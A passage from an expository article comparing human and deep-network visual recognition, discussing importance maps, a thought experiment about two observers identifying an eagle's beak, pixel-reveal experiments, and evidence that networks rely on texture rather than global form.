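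| Muzellec and colleagues | yes | yes | object only | not needed |

### Agreeing on where but not on how

Even a fair comparison of maps shows only where the evidence is. Suppose that two observers recognize an eagle by its beak, one from the hooked outline and the other from the yellow colour:

| Beak | Outline observer | Colour observer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | right | right |
| Hidden | wrong | wrong |
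| Visible but recoloured grey | right | wrong |
| Visible but straightened | wrong | right |

Any method that only hides and reveals parts of an image will give these observers identical maps. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change what the region contains while keeping it visible, as Daube and colleagues did when they rotated the heads.

Fel and colleagues also tried to measure both where the important features are and how observers use them. They showed 199 people photographs containing between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had marked as important, and gave them 0.55 seconds to say whether there was an animal. The networks saw the same pictures, and the researchers compared how quickly each observer's accuracy rose as more pixels appeared. More accurate networks again tended to agree less with people, but the harmonized transformer was an exception. Its training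 had only concerned where the important features were, so this result is better evidence for the training method than its score on the ClickMe maps.

The test has the same weakness as the 2016 comparison of minimal images. People chose the pixels, so a network that relies on other parts of the picture will seem slow to use the evidence. Similar curves also do not mean similar processing. The outline observer and the colour observer would have the same curve, since both succeed as soon as the beak appears. BagNet-33 had the curve most like the human one, even though it cannot relate distant parts of a picture, as people clearly can. Recognizing some minimal images seems to depend on that ability.

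People and networks may also differ in how they use the overall form of objects. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) notes that networks predict brain responses well, but that better object recognition does not reliably improve the predictions. As its title indicates, it attributes the similarity between networks and human vision to texture-like information that both represent, not to the overall form of objects. If that is right, a person and a network could both respond to an eagle's wing, but the network would respond mainly to the pattern of the feathers, while the person would also respond to the wing's shape.
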